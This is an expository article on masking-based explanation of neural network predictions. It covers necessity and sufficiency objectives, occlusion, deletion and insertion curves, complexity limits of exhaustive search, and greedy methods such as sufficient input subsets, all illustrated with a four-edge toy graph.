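# Greedy masking search for the inputs that matter to a neural network's prediction, and what it costs

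## What a masking search looks for

A masking search tries to explain a single prediction of a neural network. It hides parts of the input, runs the network again on what is left, and looks for a small set of parts that accounts for the prediction. This can be the set whose removal damages the prediction most, or a set that preserves the prediction when everything else is hidden. In a 200-word film review that a network classed as positive, the search might pick out three words.

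Masking search belongs to a large family of methods that explain a model by removing features. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) counted 26 such methods and showed that three choices specify each one: how it removes features, which model output it tracks, and how it summarizes the results for a person to read. Many of these methods summarize the results as one number per feature, while a masking search returns a set of features.

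### The model as a function to query

A masking search treats a trained network as a function from inputs to numbers and needs no access to its internals. The search tracks the score, usually the probability of the class that the network predicted for the full input. That class stays fixed throughout, even when the network would assign a masked input to another class, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) state explicitly in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

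A feature is any part of the input that the search can hide as a unit. In text, it is a word or a token (a word or word fragment that a language model reads as one symbol). In an image, it is a pixel or a region. In a graph, it is usually an edge, which is a connection between two nodes. Qu, Gomm and Färber (2024), in *Greedy and CoDy*, work with graphs that change over time. Their network predicts whether a particular new connection will appear, and a feature is a past event, such as one edit of a Wikipedia page.

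A mask records which features are hidden and which are kept. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, write it as a string of zeros and ones, one digit per feature. Most networks cannot accept an input with missing features, so each hidden feature needs a replacement value. For images, the replacement may be black, a constant grey, a blurred copy of the picture or the output of a generative model. For text, it may be a special mask token or a vector of zeros, or the hidden words may be deleted. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, use the feature's average value in the data. The choice of replacement can change which features appear important.

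Once the input and the replacement value are fixed, the score depends only on which features remain. We write N for the set of all features and v(S) for the score when the network sees the features in S and replacement values everywhere else, so v(N) is the score on the full input. Computing v(S) for one set S takes one run of the network, called a model evaluation. We measure the compute a search uses by the number of model evaluations.

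A small invented example will serve from here on. A network classifies a graph with four edges, A, B, C and D, and its score is

v(S) = 0.05 + 0.6 (if S contains A or B) + 0.2 (if S contains C) + 0.1 (if S contains D).

The score is 0.95 with all four edges and 0.05 with none. Edges A and B are redundant because either one raises the score by 0.6, and adding the other then has no effect.

### Necessity and sufficiency

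Under the necessity objective, the search fixes a number k and looks for the k features whose removal causes the largest score drop:

maximise v(N) − v(N∖S) over all sets S of k features,

where N∖S means every feature except those in S. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, named this score drop comprehensiveness. A high value means that the network relied on the removed words. A negative value means that it became more confident without them.

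Under the sufficiency objective, the search fixes a threshold t and looks for the smallest set that keeps the score at or above it:

minimise the size of S, subject to v(S) ≥ t.

Any set that meets the threshold is a sufficient subset. DeYoung and colleagues also have a measure for this side, v(N) − v(S), which they call sufficiency. Despite the name, a low value is better, because it means that the kept words carry nearly all of the original score. The value can be negative, because removing features doesn't always lower the score. On a set of clinical trial articles, words picked using the network's gradients had an average sufficiency of −0.138, so the network was on average more confident in its prediction from the selected words than from the whole article.

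A search can also fix a threshold and minimize the number of inputs, or fix the number and look for the best set. Qu and colleagues apply the threshold to removal, looking for the smallest set of past events whose deletion flips the prediction. Several image methods fix the size and look for the best k features to keep. Others subtract a penalty for each feature selected, so the search determines the size.

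In the four-edge example, the two objectives select different edges. The best pair to remove is A and B, which lowers the score by 0.6, while removing the next best pair, C and D, lowers it by 0.3. For a threshold of 0.8, the smallest sufficient subset is A and C (or equally B and C), with a score of 0.85. The selections differ because A and B are alternatives in an "or", so breaking it requires removing both, but either one is enough to satisfy it. The two measures therefore rank the pairs differently. A and B has better comprehensiveness (0.6 against 0.2), and A and C has better sufficiency (0.1 against 0.3).

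Shanklin and colleagues show that such reversals are possible in general, and conclude that the choice of measure is not neutral. This does not establish how often reversals occur. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) found orderings of the words in short film-review sentences that on average beat five standard explanation methods on both measures at once.

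Carter and colleagues argue that the search should look for a sufficient subset, one that supports the decision by itself. They write that a set chosen because removing it harms the prediction can be an adversarial artefact, which disrupts the prediction without showing what the network relies on, and that the set's effect still depends on the rest of the input. But a sufficient subset can leave out other evidence that would have supported the decision equally well. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tests this with images containing two patches, either of which is enough for the exact output. Extremal Perturbation, a method that looks for a small region to keep, tended to select one patch and leave out the other.

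Carter and colleagues deal with this by repeating the search. They hide the sufficient subset just found, search the remaining features for another, and stop when the remaining features together score below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6 in the example, the search finds A alone, then B alone, and then stops, because C and D together score only 0.35. Finding which features must be removed to change the prediction still requires the necessity objective, which identifies A and B as a pair.

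### Insertion and deletion curves

Both objectives require choosing a number, k or t. A common way to avoid this choice is to rank all the features and test the ranking at every size. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which explains image classifiers using random masks, introduced two curves for this. The deletion curve plots the score against the fraction of features hidden, as they are hidden one after another from the most important to the least. If the ranking is good, the score falls sharply early on, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion curve starts with everything hidden and restores the features in the same order, and a larger area is better.

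The area under a curve here means its average height over all its points, from no features to all of them. The average comprehensiveness over all sizes is then v(N) minus the deletion area, and the average sufficiency is v(N) minus the insertion area. Zhou and Shah define the two measures in this averaged form. To save computation, DeYoung and colleagues test only the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the tokens.

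Two rankings of the four edges give these curves:

| Ranking | Curve | 0 edges | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | deletion | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| A, B, C, D | insertion | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| A, C, D, B | deletion | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| A, C, D, B | insertion | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

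The column headings give the number of edges hidden in the deletion rows and restored in the insertion rows. No ranking has a smaller deletion area than A, B, C, D, and none has a larger insertion area than A, C, D, B. So the best ranking, like the best pair, depends on the measure.

A ranking is also more restricted than a search for one set of fixed size, because its top two features must include its top one. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, state that this is harmless if the best set of each size contains the best set of the size below. A single ranking is then best at every size, and optimising the area finds it. The example meets this condition when edges are kept, since the best sets are A, then A and C, then A, C and D. It fails the condition when edges are removed, because the best single edge to remove is C but the best pair is A and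 B. Choosing the best set separately at each size would lower the average score to 0.45, but no ranking gets below 0.49.

Published areas under the curves are comparable only if the procedures match. In *RISE*, Petsiuk and colleagues replace hidden pixels with a constant value for deletion but start from a blurred image for insertion, partly because the classifier may classify an oval region restored onto a blank canvas as a balloon. The order of removal also matters. The deletion formula in Møller and colleagues' paper hides the least important features first. If deletion and insertion use the same replacement value, the deletion curve is then a mirror image of the insertion curve and adds no information. When the most important features are removed first, as in *RISE*, the two curves test different sets of features.

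These measures are still in general use. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) lists the curves, comprehensiveness and sufficiency among the common tests of explanations for language models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes them in its catalogue of metrics and warns that the areas under the curves depend strongly on the replacement value.

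### Hiding one feature at a time

Occlusion is the way to rank features that takes the least computation. It hides each feature alone, records the score drop, and restores the feature before hiding the next. The importance of feature i is v(N) − v(N∖{i}), and ranking n features takes n + 1 model evaluations, including one on the full input. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) contains an early and well-known example, in which the experimenters move a grey square across a photograph and record the probability of the correct class. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". Occlusion revealed the face's importance because nothing else in the picture could substitute for it.

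Edges A and B can do each other's work, and occlusion misses both:

| Hidden edge | Score | Score drop |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0 |
| B | 0.95 | 0 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.85 | 0.1 |

Together A and B supply 0.6 of the 0.9 that separates the full graph from the empty one, yet each gets an importance of zero, so the four importances add up to only 0.3. If the two highest-ranked edges, C and D, were taken as the explanation, removing them would lose 0.3, half as much as removing A and B. Ranking the edges C, D, A, B gives a deletion area of 0.61, where 0.49 is possible, and an insertion area of 0.51, where 0.69 is possible.

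*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes the same failure in a network with two inputs, whose output stops rising once the inputs add up to 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 changes nothing. Zhou and Shah give a text example in which a review calls a film "great, superb and beautiful", and deleting any one adjective leaves the verdict unchanged. They also prove that occlusion is the best possible method for a test that removes only the single most important word. Every number in the table above is also correct. The error comes from using the effects of single removals to predict the effect of removing several features at once.

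Starting with everything hidden and restoring each feature alone does not fix this. The score for feature i is then v({i}) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty set. Edges A and B score 0.6 each, C scores 0.2 and D scores 0.1. These scores identify the right pair to remove but the wrong pair to keep, since A and B together score 0.65 while A and C score 0.85. If the network needed both A and B before it responded at all, restoring either one alone would have no effect, but occlusion would detect both. A feature's contribution depends on which others are present, and the joint effect of A and B appears only when a single model evaluation hides both.

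## Why checking every subset is infeasible

Evaluating every subset of the features is the sure way to catch a joint effect like that of A and B. This exhaustive search finds the best set for either objective and assumes nothing about how the features interact, but it takes too much computation to be feasible.

### Counting the subsets

Each of n features is either hidden or kept, so an input has 2^n possible masks: 16 for four edges, 1,024 for ten features. Every further feature doubles the number. If the search fixes the size of the set at k, the number of candidates is "n choose k", or n!/(k!(n − k)!), where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Suppose a network handles 1,000 model evaluations a second:

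| Search | Sets to evaluate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every subset of 20 features | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
| Every subset of 50 features | 1.1 × 10^15 | 36,000 years |
| Every choice of 5 features out of 100 | 75,287,520 | 21 hours |
| Every choice of 10 features out of 100 | 1.7 × 10^13 | 550 years |

Hardware a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more features in the same time, because 2^10 is roughly 1,000. Limiting the search to subsets of a small fixed size k helps much more. Finding the best three words in a 200-word film review requires trying 1,313,400 sets, which takes 22 minutes. That is manageable for one review, but 500 reviews would take over a week.

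Finding the best ranking of n features requires no more model evaluations than scoring all 2^n subsets, even though there are n! rankings, about 2.4 × 10^18 for 20 features. The insertion or deletion curve of a ranking uses only the scores of nested sets, and all the rankings share the same 2^n scores. Once a search has those scores, it can build the best ranking from smaller sets to larger ones, because the best order for restoring the features in a set S is the best order for S without some feature i, followed by i. For 20 features this takes about a million model evaluations and ten million additions, which is feasible. For 50 features the model evaluations alone would still take 36,000 years.

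### The four-edge example by enumeration

The four-edge graph has six pairs of edges. An exhaustive search for the best pair to remove therefore takes seven model evaluations, including one on the full graph, compared with five for occlusion.

| Hidden pair | Kept pair | Score | Score drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | C, D | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| A, C | B, D | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| A, D | B, C | 0.85 | 0.1 |
| B, C | A, D | 0.75 | 0.2 |
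| B, D | A, C | 0.85 | 0.1 |
| C, D | A, B | 0.65 | 0.3 |

The search finds A and B, which occlusion ranked last. Hiding one pair here leaves the other pair, so the same scores also show which pairs are best to keep, without running the model again.

Researchers have enumerated subsets only for very small inputs. Hase and colleagues ran an exhaustive search on short texts, typically of ten tokens or fewer. They allowed most of their methods about 1,000 passes through the network per explanation. A ten-token text has 1,024 subsets, so searching them all takes about as many passes as the alternatives. Searching every subset of a 20-token text takes about a thousand times as many.

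### A limit for any method that only queries the model

No method that can only run the network and read the score is guaranteed to find the best set for every network without trying every candidate.

Suppose a network scores 0.95 on the full input and on one secret set of k features, and 0.05 on every other set. For any threshold between those two scores, the secret set is the smallest sufficient subset. A search method that knows k rules out only one candidate each time it evaluates a wrong set of k features, and none when it evaluates a set of another size. As long as at least two candidates remain untried, the scores so far fit each of them equally well, so the method has no basis for choosing. In the worst case it must try all the candidates but one, which for 10 features out of 100 means about 17 trillion model evaluations. If the method doesn't know k, the candidates are all 2^n −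 1 sets other than the full input, where n is the total number of features.

Choosing sets at random doesn't avoid this problem. If the secret set is equally likely to be any of the 17 trillion, a million model evaluations have about a one in 17 million chance of finding it. The removal objective has the same problem. A network could score 0.95 whichever k features the search hides, except for one secret set whose removal lowers the score to 0.05.

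No one would expect a trained network to behave like this, since adding a single feature to the secret set destroys the prediction. But the search can be just as hard in a less extreme network. Suppose a network scores 0.05 on any set with fewer than k features and 0.95 on any set with more than k. On sets of exactly k features it scores 0.05, except for one secret set that scores 0.95. Adding a feature now never lowers the score, yet finding the smallest sufficient subset still takes nearly all the evaluations. Any k + 1 features are sufficient in this network, so a method that misses the secret set can still return a set with just one extra feature, whereas in the first network it may have only the whole input to return. A method can therefore use fewer evaluations than exhaustive search only by relying on some regularity in how the network responds to its features.

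### One replacement value or all of them

So far, each hidden feature has had one replacement value. Much of the theory uses a stricter standard, where the prediction must stay the same whatever values the hidden features take. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, separate these two standards and add a third, where the hidden features take random values and the prediction must stay the same with a chosen probability.

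The standards can disagree. Suppose a network classes "the acting is great" as positive, and still does so when mask tokens replace every word but "great". Then "great" is a sufficient subset under mask replacement but not under all replacements, because the other three words could become "acting is not", making the text "acting is not great". The standards agree in the four-edge graph because adding an edge never lowers the score, so absence is the worst value an edge can take.

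If the masked features are always replaced with the same fixed values, checking a set takes one model evaluation. If the prediction must hold under every possible replacement, a method that can only query the model may have to try every input that agrees with the kept features, as Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) point out in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*. Checking a single set of 10 out of 50 on/off features would then mean trying 2^40 inputs, which takes 35 years at 1,000 a second. The strict standard can also make explanations useless. Blanc and colleagues note that one feature may determine the output on 99 per cent of inputs, while only the complete set of features determines it on all of them.

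They avoid both problems by letting the algorithm fail on a small fraction of inputs and return sets with a small rate of error. This allows it to run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features. The guarantee covers on/off features with every combination equally likely, a distribution very different from that of text or photographs.

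Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *The Query Complexity of Certification*, keep the strict standard but assume that every possible input has a set of at most k features that fixes the output. The networks with a secret set break this assumption. Where it holds, the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to 2^k + k log n, and a known method comes within roughly a factor of k log n of that. For k = 10, 2^k is only 1,024, so the assumption removes most of the queries, but a trained network is not guaranteed to satisfy it. If, in addition, switching a feature on can never turn the output from yes to no, n queries are enough. The paper's own algorithm for this case needs a number of queries that grows as k^8 log n. For a fixed k, this grows much more slowly than n, but k^8 is already 100 million when k is 10, so the n-query method needs fewer queries for any input of ordinary size.

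### NP, coNP and the level above

The black-box argument doesn't apply to a method that can read the network's weights, because it could look for the secret set there. Complexity theory describes how much access to the weights helps. It classifies yes-or-no questions by how the time needed to answer them grows with the size of the input, which here includes the network. The class P contains the questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time.

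A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is whether any subset of at most k features is sufficient under a fixed replacement. The subset itself is the proof, and one model evaluation checks it. A question is in coNP if every "no" answer has such a proof. One example is whether a given set is sufficient under all replacements, since a single replacement that changes the prediction proves the answer is no.

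The combined problem asks whether there is a set of at most k features that is sufficient under all replacements. Even given the right set, confirming that it is sufficient is a coNP question. Problems of this form make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ. This class contains every problem that would be in NP if a computer could answer any NP question in a single step.

A problem is hard for a class if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in the class. It is complete if it also belongs to the class. Whether P equals NP is an open question. If they were equal, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy would also equal P. Assuming they differ rules out polynomial-time algorithms for every hard problem described below.

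### Networks whose weights are open to inspection

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) classified these questions for three kinds of model with on/off features. It used the strict standard, in which the features in the set must fix the prediction whatever values replace the others.

| Question | Perceptron | Decision diagram | Multilayer network |
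|---|---|---|---|
| Does this set fix the prediction? | in P | in P | coNP-complete |
| Do some k or fewer features fix it? | in P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing k or fewer features change it? | in P | in P | NP-complete |

A perceptron is a single-layer network that adds up weighted inputs and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold. Releasing a feature, so that it may take either value, can shift the total towards the other output by an amount that doesn't depend on the other features. These amounts add up, so the best k features to hold fixed are the k with the largest amounts, and sorting finds them.

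A decision diagram is a flow chart of yes-or-no tests on single features, and decision trees are the best-known kind. To check one set of fixed features, we follow every path that agrees with them and see whether any ends in a different answer. This is easy, but there are so many sets that choosing one is hard, and Barceló and colleagues proved that it remains hard even for plain decision trees. In a multilayer network, choosing a set and checking it are both hard, even with a small fixed number of layers.

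The last row of the table is close to the removal objective. An on/off feature has only one other value, so if that value is its replacement, changing the feature is the same as hiding it. The question is then whether hiding k or fewer features can flip the prediction. This question is NP-complete for multilayer networks, one level lower in the polynomial hierarchy than the corresponding question about features to keep.

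Interactions between features cause much of the difficulty. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) studies additive networks, which process features in separate small networks and sum their outputs. If each small network takes only one feature as input, a search can find the smallest subset that is sufficient under all replacements, and the number of verification queries it needs is proportional to the number of features. Each query uses a solver to check whether a network's output can change within given limits, which is an NP-complete problem. If the small networks can take a few features together, finding the smallest subset becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for neural networks in general.

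### One fixed replacement, and rough answers

Masking searches normally use one fixed replacement, so each check takes little computation. Bassan and colleagues proved that finding the smallest sufficient subset is still NP-complete with a fixed replacement. They also extended the Σ₂ᵖ result, which covers all possible replacements, from on/off features to any discrete or continuous inputs.

A network built to evaluate a logical formula shows why the search is difficult. Multilayer networks can compute any such formula. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. It computes "not x" when its input is 1 − x, and "x and y" when its input is x + y − 1. For a formula with 20 true-or-false variables, we can build a network with 1,000 features, 20 of which stand for the variables. A kept feature counts as true and a hidden one as false. The network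 answers yes if the formula is true or if all 1,000 features are present.

If some choice of values makes the formula true, a sufficient subset of at most 20 features exists; otherwise, the only sufficient subset is the whole input. A method that finds smallest sufficient subsets would therefore also determine whether some choice of values makes the formula true, which is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

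The same network can be used to show that even approximating the smallest set is hard. Suppose a method guaranteed a set no more than 49 times as large as the smallest. Whenever the formula can be made true, it would return at most 980 features, so it would also solve the satisfiability problem. Adding more idle features extends the argument to larger factors. Bassan and colleagues state the general result that, for any ε above zero, guaranteeing a set within a factor n^(1−ε) of the smallest is NP-hard under a fixed replacement. With 10,000 features and ε = 0.1, that factor is almost 4,000. Returning the whole input already guarantees a factor of n if the smallest set has at least one feature, so the theorem excludes nearly every useful guarantee. Under all replacements, they prove Σ₂ᵖ-hardness for the smaller factor n^(1/2−ε), which is about 40 for the same numbers.

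### Settling for a set with nothing to spare

A more modest goal is to find a subset-minimal set, which is a sufficient subset that contains no smaller sufficient subset. Every smallest sufficient subset is subset-minimal, but some subset-minimal sets are larger. With a threshold of 0.3 in the four-edge example, A is sufficient alone, with a score of 0.65. C and D together score 0.35, and neither reaches 0.3 without the other, so that pair is also subset-minimal, at twice the size. In their 2021 paper, Blanc and colleagues point out that a classifier with d features can have one subset-minimal set of a single feature and another of d − 1 features.

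Testing subset-minimality takes few checks when sufficiency is defined over all replacements. Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, because fewer features are left to vary. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) use this in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* to show that a sufficient set is subset-minimal if no single feature can be removed from it without losing sufficiency. A search can therefore reach a subset-minimal set with about n checks. For a multilayer network, however, each check is a coNP-complete problem.

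With a fixed replacement, each check takes one model evaluation, but testing single removals no longer rules out a smaller sufficient subset, because hiding features can raise the score. Suppose a network scores "a fine film, not bad" at 0.9 for positive, the threshold is 0.8, and the features are "fine", "not" and "bad". Hiding "not" leaves "a fine film, bad", which might score 0.3. Hiding "bad" or "fine" alone might also bring the score below the threshold. In that case no feature can be removed on its own, yet hiding "not" and "bad" together leaves "a fine film", which could score 0.95.

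Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, proved that finding even a subset-minimal set for one prediction of a neural network is NP-hard. Their result applies when the hidden features take values from a dataset and the prediction must stay the same with at least a chosen probability. The 1,000-feature network gives the same conclusion for a single fixed replacement. If the formula can be made true, the whole input contains a smaller sufficient subset, so it isn't subset-minimal. Otherwise, the whole input is the only answer. Finding any subset-minimal set therefore solves the satisfiability problem. For smallest sets, Bassan and colleagues showed that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a set within any fixed factor of the minimum size, even when the dataset holds one data point.

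### What the hardness rests on

The black-box limit needs no unproved assumption because it only counts evaluations, but the results for open weights assume that P differs from NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow listed P versus NP among the problems that AI had not solved in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, a November 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity.

Neither argument depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption that researchers often used to show that problems are hard. It held that 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas built from three-variable clauses, takes at least 2^(cn) time for n variables and some constant c above zero. An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026. Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the exponent in the new running time grows as n log log n/√(log n), slower than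 any constant multiple of n. The running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so P may well differ from NP, and every result above stands.

The new algorithm doesn't make exhaustive search any faster either. It applies to satisfiability with clauses of fixed length, not to NP problems in general. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's parameters that it is itself an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

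This kind of hardness means that no fast method works on every network, but it doesn't establish how often trained networks resemble the ones constructed in the hardness proofs. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues say that their limits do not directly determine how long heuristic methods take. For classifiers that label an input by its nearest stored example, Barceló and colleagues gave NP-hard explanation problems to general-purpose solvers, which handled hundreds of features and thousands of stored examples in under two minutes. Those solvers use a full description of a fairly simple model, whereas a masking search uses only the model's scores. Most masking searches choose one feature at a time, which takes at most n(n + 1)/2 model evaluations for n features, or 5,050 for 100 features, but does not guarantee finding the best set.

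## Greedy search by deleting and by retaining inputs

A greedy search builds its set one feature at a time and never reverses a choice. Starting from the full input, greedy deletion hides the feature whose removal lowers the score most, which suits the necessity objective. Backward selection instead hides the feature whose removal lowers the score least, so that the features the network relies on remain to the end. This suits the sufficiency objective.

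### Greedy deletion

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with every feature visible.
2. For each visible feature, run the network with that feature hidden along with all those already hidden.
3. Permanently hide the feature that gave the lowest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until k features are hidden or the network's decision changes.

The first round tries n features, the next tries n − 1, and round j tries n − j + 1. Hiding k features therefore takes

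n + (n − 1) + … + (n − k + 1) = k(2n − k + 1)/2

model evaluations, plus one on the full input if we want to know the score drop. With k = n, the search orders all the features in n(n + 1)/2 evaluations. Picking three words from a 200-word review takes 597 evaluations, where exhaustive search takes 1,313,400. Picking 10 features out of 100 takes 955 instead of 17 trillion.

The first round is the same as occlusion. Greedy deletion differs because it scores the remaining features again after each choice, which costs about k times as much as occlusion when k is small. On the four-edge graph with k = 2, it runs as follows:

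| Round | Already hidden | Score after hiding one more edge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A 0.95, B 0.95, C 0.75, D 0.85 | C |
| 2 | C | A 0.75, B 0.75, D 0.65 | D |

After 7 evaluations the search has hidden C and D, for a score drop of 0.3. It misses A and B, which are worth 0.6. Scoring the edges again doesn't help, because hiding A or B alone still changes nothing in the second round. The search would notice B's importance only after hiding A, and it has no reason to hide A. (Evaluating all six pairs would take less work on a graph this small. The savings come with larger inputs.)

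Suppose the search instead continues until the score falls below 0.5. It then hides A, which leaves the score at 0.65, and B, which lowers it to 0.05. It returns all four edges, although hiding two would be enough. A clean-up pass can remove the unnecessary edges from the result by restoring each hidden edge in turn and leaving it visible if the score stays below 0.5. Restoring C gives 0.25 and restoring D as well gives 0.35, but restoring A or B would raise the score to 0.95, so A and B stay hidden. The clean-up can't help a search limited to two edges, because that search never hides A or B.

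### Early searches on text

Martens and Provost (2011), in *Explaining Documents' Classifications*, asked why a classifier assigns a document to a class. Their later journal article, *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, defines an explanation as a minimal set of words whose removal changes the class. The main test used support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, to detect adult web pages so that advertisers could avoid them. Removing "searches" and "airline" was enough to change the class of one wrongly flagged page.

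Their search starts like greedy deletion, but it keeps the partial sets it has tried and always extends the one whose removal has lowered the score most, so it can go back to a set it passed over. In the four-edge graph, it would first reach the set of all four edges, but if it continued, it would eventually add B to the set containing only A.

For a linear classifier, Martens and Provost proved that no explanation is shorter than the first one the search finds. Each word adds a fixed amount to the score, so removing the largest contributions first is the best strategy. This guarantee does not extend to nonlinear classifiers. To see how much the search was missing, Martens and Provost tried replacing groups of words in an explanation with groups one word smaller. This shortened less than 1 per cent of the explanations, by one word, and took up to two hours per explanation. But they skipped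 cases with more than 5,000 combinations, and by their count, replacing three words in a 100-word document gives 147,440.

The search found explanations of at most 30 words for 84 per cent of the test pages with the linear classifier and 82 per cent with the nonlinear one. The smallest explanations averaged 15.1 words for the linear classifier and 11.1 for the nonlinear one. Finding the first explanation took an average of 3 seconds for the linear classifier and 169 for the nonlinear one, mainly because each evaluation of the nonlinear classifier was slower.

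*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) describes a search for words whose removal flips a neural network's sentiment decision. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning, selects the words to remove.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) worked in the opposite direction in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. Their method, input reduction, removes the least important word, scores the remaining words again, and repeats until the prediction changes. This form of backward selection uses gradients in place of most model evaluations. They added a beam search that considered up to five candidate words for removal at each step.

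The reduced questions averaged 2.27 words when they were about a passage of text and 2.30 when they were about an image. In one case, the network was given a passage about the inventor Nikola Tesla and correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It gave the same answer when the question was reduced to "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. When people answered the passage questions, their score on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answer fell from 80.6 with the full question to 31.7 with the reduced one. The networks date from 2018, but the result is relevant to any search for sufficient subsets because it shows that a set of words can be enough for a network's prediction and still make no sense to a reader.

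### Sufficient input subsets

Carter and colleagues turned backward selection into a complete method for the sufficiency objective. Given a threshold t, they look for a collection of sets that don't overlap and that meet three criteria:

- Each set is a sufficient subset.
- No set contains a smaller sufficient subset.
- Once all the sets in the collection are hidden, the remaining features score below t.

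They approximate such a collection with three procedures.

**BackSelect** ranks features by hiding them one at a time. At each step, it tries hiding each visible feature, then permanently hides the one whose removal leaves the highest score. It stops when no features are visible. The prediction depends most on the features hidden last.

**FindSIS** builds one sufficient subset from that order. It starts with every feature hidden and restores them in reverse order, beginning with the last one hidden, until the score reaches t.

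**SIScollection** runs BackSelect and FindSIS, sets aside the subset they return, and repeats on the remaining features. It stops when those features together score below t.

Here is the method on the four-edge graph with a threshold of 0.6, where ties go to the edge that comes first in the alphabet:

| Sweep | Visible edges | Score after hiding one more edge | Hidden next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A 0.95, B 0.95, C 0.75, D 0.85 | A |
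| 1 | B, C, D | B 0.35, C 0.75, D 0.85 | D |
| 1 | B, C | B 0.25, C 0.65 | C |
| 1 | B | B 0.05 | B |
| 2 | A, C, D | A 0.35, C 0.75, D 0.85 | D |
| 2 | A, C | A 0.25, C 0.65 | C |
| 2 | A | A 0.05 | A |

After the first sweep, FindSIS restores B, which scores 0.65 alone, and returns {B}. The second sweep returns {A}. C and D then score below the threshold, so the method stops. Hiding both sets removes the decision. Hiding the two edges chosen by occlusion or by greedy deletion did not. The order of the two sets depends only on how the method breaks the tie between A and B.

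The rule against overlap keeps the computation and the number of sets manageable, but it can leave out relevant features. With a threshold of 0.8, the first sweep returns {B, C}, which scores 0.85. The remaining features, A and D, score only 0.75 together, so the method stops. {A, C} would have served just as well as {B, C}, but C is already taken, so A is missing from the collection even though it can do everything B can.

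A sweep over n features takes n(n + 1)/2 evaluations, and finding K sets takes at most K + 1 sweeps, none larger than this. For a 28 × 28 pixel image, one sweep takes 307,720 evaluations, or about five minutes at 1,000 a second. The evaluations within a round don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can run them in batches, and only the n rounds have to run in sequence. A later version uses gradients to reduce the number of evaluations.

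### Why the sweep has to run to the end

BackSelect continues until it has hidden every input, even after the score falls below the threshold, because the score can recover.

In the earlier review, "a fine film, not bad", the threshold is 0.8. If the score is 0.3 with "not" hidden, 0.5 with "fine" hidden and 0.6 with "bad" hidden, all three scores are below the threshold, so a search that stopped there would return all three words. The full sweep hides "bad" and then "not", which leaves "a fine film" with a score of 0.95. FindSIS starts from the empty set and adds words, so it returns "fine" alone.

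Carter and colleagues found the same thing in an image of a handwritten 9, with a threshold of 0.7. As BackSelect hid pixels, the network's score fell below the threshold, rose back above it, and fell again. Stopping at the first fall would have produced a set that scored 0.700. The full sweep produced a smaller set that scored 0.704 and looked more like a recognisable part of the digit.

Some recent searches stop early. In *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, Chowdhury and Manocha (2026) studied the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before an answer, treating each step as a feature. Their search removes a step only if the answer stays the same, and stops when removing any one of the remaining steps would change it. It kept 54 per cent of the steps on average. They point out that removing several steps at once may reveal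 a smaller sufficient subset, so the traces may be even more redundant than this figure suggests. A full sweep would have needed few extra checks. For a trace of ten steps that the search cuts to five, it takes 55 checks, compared with 45 when stopping early.

### What the method guarantees

Carter and colleagues prove that removing any single feature from a returned set takes the score below the threshold, and that the returned set is the smallest of the sufficient sets the sweep tried.

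The proof relies on BackSelect trying sets of the same size in each round and keeping the one with the highest score. FindSIS returns the smallest kept set that reaches the threshold. At every smaller size, the best set tried fell short, so all the others tried did too, including every set made by removing one feature from the returned set.

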